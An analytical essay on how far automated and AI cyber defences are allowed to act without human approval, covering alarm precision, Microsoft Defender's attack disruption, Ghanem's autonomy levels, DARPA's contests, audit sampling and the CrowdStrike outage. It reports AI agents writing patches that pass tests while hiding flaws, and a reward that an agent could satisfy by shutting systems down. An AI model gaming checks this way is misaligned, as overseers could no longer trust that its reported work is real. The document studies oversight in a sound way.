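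Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one per 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be true. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2 percent of its alarms would be true. The detection rate mattered much less. If the detector with the lower false-alarm rate caught only 70 percent of intrusions, the share of true alarms would fall from 66 to 58 percent.

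Axelsson expected people to stop paying attention long before the share of true alarms fell to 2 percent. Nobody had yet run experiments on this with intrusion alarms, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false.

When p is about 1 percent, as in the example with ten malicious events, L has to be more than 101 times D. Suppose that mistakenly disconnecting an employee's computer from the network costs $200 in lost work. Automatic disconnection is then worthwhile only if waiting for review during a real attack would cost more than about $20,000. If mistakenly blocking an address that nobody uses costs one cent on average, automatic blocking is worthwhile once waiting would cost more than about a dollar. Low-regret actions are worth automating because D is so close to zero that p hardly matters.

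### What the pilots measured

APL tried its method in two pilots. Both used the Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD) framework, whose stated aim is to move people from carrying out responses to planning and approving them.

One pilot involved Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas, Maricopa County in Arizona, and a centre that shares warnings among state and local governments. Security Magazine describes it as a one-year trial on live government systems. CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response* reports that the average time between identifying an indicator and blocking it fell from three days to about three minutes.

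The result is easy to believe, because an analyst doesn't need three days to check an address, so most of that time must have been spent waiting. But faster blocking doesn't show that attacks were prevented, and CISA, which funded the pilot, reports neither how many attacks the blocks stopped nor how often they interrupted legitimate work. Johns Hopkins APL reported in December 2020 that the pilot's feed was still in active use, which is some sign that participants found the system useful.

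APL had run the other pilot in 2018 with three financial institutions and the organisation through which financial firms share warnings. Frick compared the average time per indicator with the time the manual process took:

| Step | With automation | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare and publish the indicator | 1 minute | 5 hours 49 minutes |
| Start the response | 3 minutes | 4 hours |
| Block the indicator and close the ticket | 3 hours 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
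| Total | 3 hours 7 minutes | 9 hours 59 minutes |

The last step took about 18 times as long with automation as by hand. The pilot still required a person to approve and close out each indicator, and indicators waited about three hours for that. Without the wait, the whole process would have taken around seven minutes.

The totals are approximate because they combine medians for the first step with averages for the others. The automated feed covered only 31 percent of the 5,275 indicators in the manually prepared feed, so it was far from replacing the analysts.

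Johns Hopkins APL has also advertised a reduction from 11 hours to 10 minutes. It announced this figure in November 2017, several months before the finance pilot's automated workflows began running, so the figure is not the pilot's result. APL repeated it in July 2020 without explaining how it had measured the reduction, and added that some preapproved responses took only one second.

Frick also reports that organisations in the pilots used their analysts' time more efficiently when analysts reviewed the automation's performance and fixed its problems than when they reviewed each indicator before the block. Frick mentions metrics but doesn't give them. The finding fits Ghanem's hypothesis that auditing a sample of actions can work better than approving all of them, but it is weak evidence for it. Saving time doesn't mean catching more mistakes, and mistakenly blocking an unused address would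 do little harm even if nobody caught it.

### Responding to an attack in progress

Once an attacker is using an employee's computer or account, almost any effective response will interrupt the employee's work. D is then well above zero, so a defence that acts without human approval needs a much higher p. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security software, is based on this idea.

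According to Microsoft, the feature combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies which devices and accounts the attacker controls, and then restricts those. Microsoft says it keeps the precision of the detectors behind these actions at 99 percent or higher, based on real use. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, so it corresponds to p. At 99 percent, acting at once is worthwhile unless a mistake would do at least 99 times as much damage as waiting.

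A single detector would struggle to achieve this. In the earlier example, with ten malicious events in a million, it would have to raise no more than about one false alarm per ten million harmless events. Combining detectors makes the target more realistic. If the defence acted only when two independent detectors like the one in that example both raised an alarm, about 91 percent of its actions would be correct. With three, the figure would be more than 99.9 percent. In practice, detectors are never fully independent. For example, an administrator's unusual but legitimate script might set off all of them.

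Gathering more evidence also gives the attacker time to continue. In the QNET case, Defender spent 102 of the 128 seconds combining evidence. Responding to every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that set how long to wait before responding.

Microsoft's documentation describes four main responses:

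| Response | What Defender does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | Blocks communication with the suspicious device | A security operator releases it |
| Isolate a device (in preview) | Blocks most of the device's traffic, but keeps it connected to security services | Ends automatically after a set time, or earlier if an operator releases it |
| Contain a user | Limits what the account can do on protected devices, without disabling the account itself | Temporary, and an operator can undo it |
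| Disable a user | Suspends the account | An operator enables it again |

iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* notes that isolation is aimed at employees' workstations, where a mistake is less likely to stop a whole business than it would be on a server. Defender lists its actions in a log called the Action center. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that an operator can release a device or re-enable an account from there. Undoing an action doesn't remove the attacker, however, so an operator who releases a compromised device too early may simply let the attack resume.

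Other software can also reverse Defender's actions by accident. Some companies run software that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account, and Microsoft warns that it could re-enable an account Defender had just disabled to lock out an attacker.

Customers can limit what the system may act on by exempting particular users, groups of devices or internet addresses, although Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it. They have to open a support case to turn the feature off completely.

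Microsoft states that attack disruption in Defender can act without manual approval on device groups set to a "semi" automatic level, and that a customer who wants to exempt a group has to choose "no automated response". One of the semi levels is labeled "require approval for all folders", so an administrator might reasonably expect Defender to wait for approval before doing anything drastic to those devices. An administrator who chooses it for that reason hasn't meaningfully given permission in advance, because they don't understand what the setting allows.

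### A general scheme for setting the limits

APL's method covers one kind of action, and Microsoft's product covers a handful. Ghanem's five-level scheme, which includes the rule about decision windows, is meant for all the actions involved in building, defending and testing software. It assigns each action a maximum level of autonomy, based on five criteria:

- **Consequence:** how much harm a wrong action would do.
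- **Reversibility:** whether people can undo it, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion.
- **Time-criticality:** whether the decision window is shorter than a competent review.
- **Verifiability:** whether something independent of the acting model can check the action, such as a fixed software test.
- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can influence the information that the machine acts on, or whether the action changes part of the defence itself, such as its training data.

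| Level | Division of work | When Ghanem permits it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person acts, perhaps with information from the machine | No conditions | Any action |
| L1, advisory | The machine proposes, and a person decides and acts | Verifiability is low, and either consequence or exposure is high | Interpreting odd behaviour in an industrial control system |
| L2, approved | The machine acts after a person approves the action | The action is harmful if wrong or hard to reverse, and there is time for an informed review | Adding AI-written login code to a product |
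| L3, bounded | The machine acts within an envelope, and a person can stop it and audits a sample | The action is reversible or verifiable, and there is no time for a review | Blocking a source of traffic, with automatic expiry |
| L4, full | The machine acts, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all | The action is quick to undo, low in consequence, easy to verify and hard for attackers to influence | Removing duplicate alerts |

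An action can also qualify for L3 if it meets all but one of the conditions for L4. The same type of action can move between levels. For example, isolating a production server is L3 if the organisation has tested a way to restore it automatically, and L2 otherwise. At L2, Ghanem wants reviewers to form their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, so that they don't just adopt it.

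Some decisions always belong to people, including changing the envelope, changing what the system is supposed to do, accepting the remaining risk, switching off a safeguard, and retraining or replacing a model. If a machine could widen its own envelope, the envelope would hardly limit it. Ghanem would also record the name of the person who widens the envelope each time.

Ghanem's scheme is difficult to reconcile with how companies buy security software. Microsoft continually evaluates and updates its detectors, which can change when Defender acts on a customer's network. People at Microsoft oversee those changes, but the accountable person at the customer doesn't approve each one. A customer who followed the scheme strictly would have to review every update that replaced a model, or treat the choice of vendor as approval of all later updates. Most customers probably do the latter already.

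The scheme is a proposal, and Ghanem states that the article reports no new experiment. Each organisation sets its own thresholds for "high" and "low", so two competent security teams could apply the scheme to the same action and get different answers.

The rules also conflict in places. Ghanem describes reversibility as the defining property of an action inside an envelope, but the conditions for L3 would allow an irreversible action if it were verifiable and urgent. Blocking hostile traffic raises a more practical problem. Attackers produce that traffic, so exposure is high, and there is often no independent way to confirm that a source is malicious. Under the conditions for L1, the machine should only give advice. Yet blocking a source is Ghanem's example of L3, and Ghanem doesn't explain which condition takes precedence.

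### Can attackers turn the defence against its owner?

An attacker who knows what triggers an automatic defence can trigger it on purpose. For example, many organisations lock an account after several wrong passwords, which stops an attacker from guessing indefinitely. But as *Account Lockouts* points out, attackers can often work out usernames from email addresses and then lock people out just by entering wrong passwords.

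APL's 2018 paper gives this same lockout rule as an example of a low-regret action. That description is fair when one employee forgets a password, but less so when an attacker locks out a whole department. D was low only because the paper's examples assumed that mistakes would be accidental.

Enriquez (2026), a student at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, argues in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* that attackers can trigger defences like Microsoft Defender to disrupt the networks they protect. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes the paper's experiment, in which Enriquez set up a test network with 18 user accounts and imitated an attacker working through several of them. When Defender detected an attack with enough confidence to act, it disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's,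 which left the network's domain inaccessible.

High precision would not have prevented this, because Defender correctly detected in the test that someone was misusing accounts. The problem was the combined effect of disabling them. Disabling one account stops one person from working, but disabling every administrator's account may leave nobody able to repair the network. A defence that applies the act-or-wait rule to each account separately will not account for this.

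This was a single test on a small network, and the attacker needed access to several accounts beforehand, which was already enough to do serious harm. Still, locking out the administrators could be useful at the start of a larger attack. Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that attackers could use badly configured defences to delay the response in this way.

Automatic responses can also confuse the people they are supposed to help. Enriquez describes a 2025 incident in which an employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The organisation's analysts didn't realise Defender had done this, mistook the restrictions for signs of a spreading attack, and called in the security leadership.

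APL's method is harder to exploit because its definition of low regret already allows for the warning being wrong. An attacker might get a hospital supplier's address onto a list of malicious addresses, but if the hospital used that supplier, its software would find the address on the allow list or in its own records and wouldn't block it automatically based on the warning alone. Attackers may have more success making their own address look familiar. If they persuade one employee to click on a link, the address acquires a local history and no longer qualifies for the immediate block.

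Microsoft declined to comment on Enriquez's paper, but told CSO Online that customers should leave attack disruption on and exempt specific users or devices where necessary. Exempting an administrator's account would have prevented the total lockout in the test, but it would also have given the attacker a good reason to steal that account, since Defender would no longer disable it automatically. It is safer to exempt one emergency account that nobody uses for daily work, and to alert a person whenever anyone logs in with it.

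Ghanem's envelope for automatic blocking includes expiry and rate limits. Expiry limits how long a block provoked by an attacker can last, but the attacker may be able to provoke another, and a short block also frees a real attacker sooner. A rate limit caps how much the machine can do without human approval. With a limit of three accounts an hour, 15 of the 18 accounts in Enriquez's test would still have been working after the first hour. But an attacker who knew the limit could use it up on three unimportant accounts and then continue with a fourth. The defence would therefore have to call a person as soon as it reached the limit, and that person would need an account that still worked.

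## What do trials and isolation prove before a system acts for real?

Enriquez's experiment locked every administrator out of a network but harmed nobody, because the network existed only for the test. Engineers use this kind of isolation for rehearsal, letting a system act where its mistakes have no real consequences. Isolation can also confine a system while it does real work, as the sandboxes around many AI agents do.

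A trial produces a record of what the system did, which people can study without hurry before deciding whether to let the system act without approval. Because they judge this record instead of each live action, their judgement holds only where real conditions resemble those of the trial.

### A contest that banned human help

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has staged two large public trials of autonomous cyber defence. In one, the Cyber Grand Challenge, seven machines defended copies of the same programs and attacked their rivals' copies. The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 and ran for 96 rounds over just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

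The teams could only watch the final. DARPA's *Event Information for Finalists* (2016) warned them that they would lose access to their machines the afternoon before. If the hardware failed, referees might reinstall a team's software, but the team could not help. The machines would get no signal that the final had begun, and might have to play other games first.

Under DARPA's *CFE Event Plan* (2016), officials put an air gap around the machines by removing every wireless device and disconnecting every cable that led outside. Data could leave but not enter. The gap was meant to enforce the ban on human help, but it also kept the machines' attacks away from other computers.

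The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. A program on DECREE could not store files and could make only seven kinds of request to the system, such as sending or receiving data, compared with several hundred on Linux. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes building the machine that came third. Many of the team's members thought DECREE's simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

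### How the scoring set protection against disruption

A defender can make any program perfectly secure by replacing it with one that does nothing. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explained how the organisers designed the scoring to prevent this. In each round, a machine's score for each program was

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1. It fell if a patched program failed its functional tests, ran slower or used more memory than the original, although the organisers did not penalise the first 5 percent of extra time or memory. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program during the round, and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the machine broke into through that program. Installing a patch took the program out of service for a round, so it scored zero for that round.

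Because the score multiplied its terms, a bad patch could lower it more than an attack. If evaluation stayed at 1, an unpatched program under attack scored 1, while a patched program that nobody could break into scored twice its availability. A patch that cut availability below one half was therefore worse than leaving the flaw open.

Even a perfect patch had a price. If nobody was attacking the program yet, the round out of service cost 2 points. The patch then saved 1 point in each later round in which a rival would have broken in. Let p be the probability that rivals would ever have broken in, and n the number of rounds for which they would have kept doing so. Patching in advance paid only if

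pn > 2

Team Shellphish assumed that rivals would break into about 70 percent of programs, because competitors had crashed roughly that share in the qualifying event. At that rate, three rounds of attacks would justify a patch, so the team told its machine, Mechanical Phish, to patch everything. But according to Price and colleagues, rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 programs in the final, or 24 percent. At that rate, it took more than eight rounds of attacks to justify a patch.

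Other teams weighed the same drawbacks differently. One machine generally patched a program only after signs of a break-in, while another patched half of its programs whether or not anyone had attacked them. Price and colleagues thought it best to wait for a successful attack before patching, though Team Shellphish had found such attacks very hard to detect.

### Where the rehearsals misled the teams

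Before the final, Team Shellphish tested its patches on the programs from the qualifying event. Fewer than 2 percent of the patches broke a program or slowed it unacceptably, so the team stopped testing for these problems. In the final, the team's system, Mechanical Phish, had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches, or 22 percent. The conditions must have changed, because if the true failure rate had been 2 percent and the failures independent, the odds of that many would have been far below one in a billion.

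The final used new programs, and performance measurements turned out to be unreliable. When Mechanical Phish patched one program in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped sharply for two rounds. The machine responded by withdrawing all of those patches, although they had not changed.

DARPA's practice games had lasted only about five rounds each, too short to show how the machines would handle a full day's load. Several appeared to fail from overload in the final. Even the winner, Mayhem, was not working for much of the second half.

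Team Shellphish later recalculated its score under other strategies:

| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every program once (what it did) | 254,452 | Third |
| Patch a program only after attacking rivals through it | 271,506 | First |
| Attack, but never patch | 267,065 | Second |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | Third |

fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, made a separate calculation from the raw scores and also found that a machine that did nothing would have come third. Both calculations have the same weakness. Some machines may have held back attacks because every rival had already patched the flaw, and those attacks would have worked against a machine that never patched.

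DARPA (2016) announced that the contest had given "clear proof of principle" that machine-speed cyber defence was possible. The machines did find, exploit and repair flaws without help, which supports this claim. But most of them would have scored higher by leaving their programs alone, so the result gives little reason to let them patch a real network. However, the scoring probably undervalued patches, because a patch for a flaw that no rival found earned nothing but would still be useful to a real company.

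Some of the tricks that worked in the contest depended on its artificial setting. The organisers had padded the small programs with unnecessary data and calculations, so that a modest patch would not look like a huge increase in computing time or memory. Teams learned to remove this padding, which software outside a contest rarely has, and used the freed computing time and memory for general-purpose defences. As a result, many patched programs ran faster than the originals.

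Another team exploited the difference between testing and reality. It gave most of its patched programs a decoy flaw that could be reached in rivals' analysis tools but not on the contest's own hardware. Several opposing machines wasted attacks on these decoys. An attacker could use the same method against any defence that tests suspicious software in an artificial environment before deciding whether to block it.

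Mayhem's victory earned it a place the next day in the annual hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, against 14 human teams. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, had said in a statement from DARPA (2016) that any finish except last "would be shocking". LegitBS (2016), the contest's organisers, reported that Mayhem did come last, with 72,047 points against the winners' 113,555. The next team had only 73,368, and Mayhem had moved ahead of human teams many times during the game. We can't learn much about current systems from a result this old, but it shows that Mayhem's win over six other machines had been a poor guide to its chances against people.

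### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025), came closer to real conditions. Teams' systems used language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source software, though the organisers had planted most of the flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 in language-model credit.

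DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). Part of the announcement says they patched 68 percent of the flaws they found, and Ghanem repeats this, but the correct figure is 80 percent. Both rates were much higher than in the semifinal a year earlier, when the systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

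DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* specifies that this was the cost per successful task, and that proving a flaw, patching it, assessing a bug report and linking these results together each counted separately. The figure is therefore too low as an estimate of the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $6,600 for each distinct flaw they patched, including real ones. That is too high as an estimate for one system, because the teams duplicated each other's work.

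DARPA had learned from the short practice games of 2016. Before the final, the organisers held three unscored rounds under the same rules, which Zhang and colleagues credit with preventing later failures. Even so, the systems that finished second and third both stopped working partway through the final, and another crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because its system kept running. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system using only basic techniques would have ranked among the top three if it had applied them reliably.

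The contest also gave its systems help that a real project might not provide. Every scored challenge came with at least one harness, a small program that feeds test inputs into the software. Someone has to write these harnesses, and they give a system a starting point for its search.

### Do patches that pass the tests actually work?

An automatic test can check that a patched program still builds, no longer crashes on the input that exposed the flaw, and passes the project's existing tests. Zhang and colleagues examined how much this proves by giving the contest's planted flaws to two simpler AI agents and having two people independently review every patch that passed. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches (38 percent) from one agent and 26 of 57 (46 percent) from the other.

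Some of these patches hid the symptom and left the flaw in place. For example, when a program could get stuck in an endless loop, the agent might limit the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Other patches changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures, and the project's tests didn't check those colours.

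Both agents used a model from early 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Weak tests are harder to fix by improving the model, because a faulty patch will pass if no test covers its fault, however capable the model that wrote it. Reviewing the 110 patches took two person-weeks, or about 44 minutes per patch if a week is 40 hours. An organisation that skipped this review would have installed 46 faulty patches.

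The finalists' own patches were mostly better, but their accuracy varied widely. Of the five teams for which Zhang and colleagues give a figure, the best had no incorrect patches, while only 23 percent of the worst team's patches were correct. The scoring penalized errors fairly lightly. If half of a team's submissions on a challenge were wrong, it lost only 6 percent of its score for that challenge. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project would probably be less tolerant if five out of ten patches were wrong.

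The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches for them, while Zhang and colleagues counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. All 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java software, and three fixed flaws that no system had demonstrated with a working attack.

DARPA said it was disclosing the flaws to the projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into their code, so these patches did not go straight into use. In at least one case the maintainers had already found and fixed the flaw. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues report how many patches the maintainers accepted. That number would be a better guide than the contest score to whether AI-written patches are ready to skip human review. Without it, the contest is good evidence that AI systems can give maintainers useful patches to review, but much weaker evidence that maintainers could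 stop reviewing them.

### Training defenders in simulated networks

A system can be trained in isolation as well as tested there. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in a simulation, which calculates the effect of each action and returns a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. A training program then adjusts the agent to make actions with higher rewards more likely. The agent may need a huge number of attempts, most of them bad, so training it from scratch on a working network would be reckless.

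CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed this field with the Alan Turing Institute in the early 2020s. It found that governments and companies had begun to build simulated networks for training, and that researchers were competing in the CAGE Challenges, a series of contests to produce the best defensive agent. In one widely used simulation, choosing an action and calculating its reward took about four milliseconds. At that speed, an agent can practise 20,000 actions in about 80 seconds.

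However, the simulations were very simple. The second CAGE Challenge had a network of 13 computers, each of which could be in only a few states, such as clean or infected. The defender had 158 possible actions, including monitoring the network, cleaning a computer and setting up a decoy. By comparison, CSET calculated that ten computers with ten programs each, and ten security settings per program, have 1,000 settings to change. The winning agent considered only 36 of the 158 actions and had about 21,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 8.2 million for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go.

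Larger agents and more detailed simulations can deal with some of this. Making the simulated attacker realistic is harder. The attackers in the CAGE Challenges followed scripts written by the organisers, and the winning agent contained separate neural networks for the two attackers it might face. That design made sense for the competition, but a real intruder might behave like neither attacker.

The choice of reward causes trouble too. In CSET's example, an agent whose goal is to keep malware off all systems could succeed by turning every system off. The organisers of the Cyber Grand Challenge also had to stop teams from submitting programs that did nothing, so they multiplied security by availability. They could measure availability because they had written thousands of tests to check whether each program still worked. Few companies have tests that check whether the whole business still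 works, so an agent might learn to sacrifice something that nobody thought to include in the reward.

CSET found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use at the time. Its demanding definition required a system to devise its own responses to situations it hadn't seen before. Products such as Darktrace's and Microsoft's already acted alone, but chose from a much shorter list of responses. CSET's conditions for wider use included the ability to work in real networks that don't exactly match the training network.

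Flawed data can also make a trial misleading. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a model for finding vulnerable code scored 68 percent on a popular benchmark. After researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples, its score on the same task fell to about 3 percent. Duplicates can inflate a score because a model can repeat answers it memorized in training.

### Watching live traffic without blocking it

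A defender can avoid the problems of an imitation network by testing on the real one. In detection-only mode, a blocking system lets all live traffic through and records what it would have blocked. Staff then search the record for legitimate traffic, correct the rules that would have blocked it, and switch on blocking for the most reliable rules first.

A defender can estimate how long such a trial should last. Suppose the system wrongly flags each harmless event with probability q, independently of the others. The probability of no false alarms in N harmless events is (1 − q)ᴺ, which falls to about 5 percent when N reaches 3/q. To be fairly confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, the defender therefore needs about 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm. The small site in Axelsson's example, with a million records a day, would produce that many in about seven hours.

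Seven hours would be far too short in practice, because mistakes aren't independent. They tend to come from rare activities that even a month-long trial could miss, such as a server being restored from a backup or the payroll department making its yearly visit to a tax website.

It is much harder to check how often the system is right when it decides to act. By the same calculation, a company would need about 300 correct decisions in a row to confirm the 99 percent precision that Microsoft reports for its attack disruption feature. Hardly any company suffers that many serious attacks. Microsoft can combine data from many customers, but a single customer mostly has to trust Microsoft's figure or stage its own attacks, which may not resemble real ones.

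Detection-only mode also doesn't show the consequences of blocking. In Enriquez's experiment, the log would have listed 18 accounts to disable, each for a good reason, and someone would have had to notice that the list included every administrator. Real attackers also react when blocked, for example by moving to another computer, but in detection-only mode the attack continues unblocked. The system may keep recommending responses to an attack that its first block would have ended.

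During a trial, the network lacks the protection the system is supposed to provide. An attack could then unfold like Heinemeyer's five-day ransomware case, in which the software recommended blocks that nobody approved. A defender can reduce this risk by keeping the old defences running and letting the new system block clearly malicious traffic from the start.

Trial results also go out of date, because they apply to the software version tested and the network as it was then. If the vendor replaces a detector, or the company acquires a firm whose staff use different programs, the defender has much less reason to trust the old results. Vendors can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few customers first. The defender can return the affected rules to detection-only mode for a while, but if updates arrived every few days, there would be little time to test each one before the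 next.

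## What do audits and undoing achieve after the action?

A trial doesn't cover rules that a vendor rewrites afterwards, so someone also has to audit what a defence did on the live network and roll back its mistakes. An organisation that is good at auditing may still be bad at rollback, and vice versa.

### What a record has to hold

Suppose defensive software disconnects a hospital's billing server at 02:14, and an auditor reads the log the next morning. An entry like "disconnected server 12" is almost useless. To judge the action, the auditor needs to know which connections the software cut and for how long, what evidence it had at the time, and which version of which rule it applied. The entry should also name the person who authorised the rule and state the rule's limits. Without that, the auditor can't tell whether the software exceeded its limits or someone set them badly, and these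 problems need different fixes. The entry should also include the server's previous settings so that someone can undo the action.

Auditors need to know which version of a rule was used because bad evidence can look convincing. Cloudflare (2025) described an outage on 18 November 2025 in which a faulty data file made part of its network give every visitor a "bot score" of zero. As a result, customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots blocked many real people. A log of the scores alone would have made each block look justified, so an auditor would also have needed to know which data file produced the scores.

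The acting system must not be able to alter the record of its actions. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over a defence would erase the traces, and an ordinary fault can corrupt both the actions and the record. One solution is to send each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but won't change old ones. Engineers can also add to each entry a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. This only helps if somebody keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere, since an attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain.

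Even a record that nobody has altered can be wrong if it describes what a system was supposed to be doing. *Incident Report* (Over, 2026) describes a failure at Railway, which hosts other companies' software. Railway's automatic abuse defence shut down customers' programs by mistake, but the dashboard still showed them as active. An auditor would have had to check whether the programs were responding.

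### How many actions must an auditor read?

The formula that gives the length of a detection-only trial also gives the size of an audit sample. If a share q of a machine's actions are wrong, an auditor who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error has to read n randomly chosen actions, where

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

| Share of actions that are wrong | Actions to read | Time at 30 seconds each | Time at 10 minutes each |
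|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 minutes | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours | 499 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 250 hours | 4,993 hours |

The sample size an auditor needs hardly depends on how many actions the machine takes, as long as that number is much larger than the sample. A sample of 299 works about as well for 30 million actions as for 30,000, which makes sampling attractive at high volume.

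The table assumes that the auditor recognises every error. When 1 percent of actions are wrong, an auditor who spots only half of the errors must read 598 actions, rather than 299, to have the same chance of finding one. Finding one error also tells the auditor little about how common errors are. One error in 299 actions is compatible with a true rate between about 0.01 and 1.9 percent, so the auditor would have to read many more actions to find out whether the problem is serious.

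Random sampling works best for errors that repeat. If an agent took 72,000 actions and one was disastrous, a random sample of 299 would have a 0.4 percent chance of including it. It makes sense to read every action of a rare and dangerous kind, such as disabling an administrator's account, and to sample the rest.

A sample of a defence's actions also can't reveal the attacks it didn't act on. To find those, an auditor has to sample the events the defence let through, and attacks are extremely rare among them. At Axelsson's small site, 20 records in a million came from intrusions. Even if the defence had missed all of them, an auditor would have needed to read about 150,000 records for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

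Complaints can find errors that sampling would probably miss. Aabo's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes how the code-hosting site GitHub left emergency defences running after the emergencies ended. The defences were wrongly blocking 0.003 to 0.004 percent of all traffic. An auditor sampling the traffic at random would have had to read between 75,000 and 100,000 requests to be reasonably sure of seeing one wrongful block. User feedback led GitHub to the problem. But complaints only work if the people affected notice the error or attack and can reach someone who will listen.

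### What delay costs

An agent that takes 50 actions a minute takes 72,000 a day. If a new fault makes 1 percent of them wrong, the agent may make 720 mistakes before a daily audit begins.

The auditor could spread the same 299 reviews evenly over the day and read each sampled action as soon as it happened. On average, the first error would turn up after 100 reviews, or about eight hours, by which time the machine would have made around 240 mistakes. To be 95 percent sure of finding the fault within any given hour, the auditor would have to read 299 actions every hour. That comes to 7,176 a day, or about 60 hours of work at 30 seconds each.

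Delays can be much longer than a day. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) reports that the chat service Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts between May and July 2026. Its AI moderation system had mistaken harmless images, such as spreadsheets and chessboards, for harmful content, and the bans bypassed human review. Discord fixed the bug, which protected users who posted such images afterwards, but it also had to restore the accounts it had already banned.

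In defences generally, an audit can correct a rule and so protect later cases, but only rollback repairs the case being audited. How well rollback works depends on what the action changed and whether the tools for undoing it still work, as several failures of security software show.

### Why withdrawing CrowdStrike's update was not enough

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. This was under 1 percent of Windows devices, but it caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes later.

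People wrote the update, so no machine chose a bad action here. But customers' computers installed it without anyone's approval, because CrowdStrike wanted its software to keep up with new attack techniques. The update contained patterns of suspicious behaviour for the software to look for, which CrowdStrike treated as data rather than as new code.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the company's checks missed the fault. The definition for this type of pattern listed 21 pieces of information about an event, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The four patterns CrowdStrike released in March and April also left the 21st position unused and worked as expected.

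One of the two patterns released in July was the first to require a particular value in the 21st position. A validation program checked it against the same mistaken definition, which called for 21 values. When the software on a customer's computer looked for the 21st value, it read memory past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike decided to release the July patterns partly because four earlier releases had succeeded. Four successes are weak evidence, even if the cases are similar. By the arithmetic used for audits, they only make it unlikely that more than about 53 percent of releases fail. These four were even weaker evidence because none of them had tested the part that was broken.

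Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that had already crashed still had the faulty file on disk. Windows loads CrowdStrike's driver, a component that works deep inside the operating system, early in startup so that it can catch malware that also loads early. Many computers therefore crashed again at each restart, often before they could download the corrected file. Somebody usually had to start each of these computers in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

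Repairing 8.5 million computers this way, at ten minutes each, would take about 1.4 million hours. Some computers recovered more easily, so the real total was probably lower. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows installations online was back to about 99 percent of its level before the update.

*Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026) describes a mistake that was easier to reverse. Root certificates are files that computers use to check whether websites and programs are genuine. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) traces the false alarms to an update on 30 April, after which some administrators found that Defender had removed trusted certificates. Hanspal, writing for the certificate company DigiCert, said a further update should restore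 them automatically. The affected computers could still start up and receive updates, so Microsoft could send the repair in another update.

### How Cloudflare's protections spread everywhere at once

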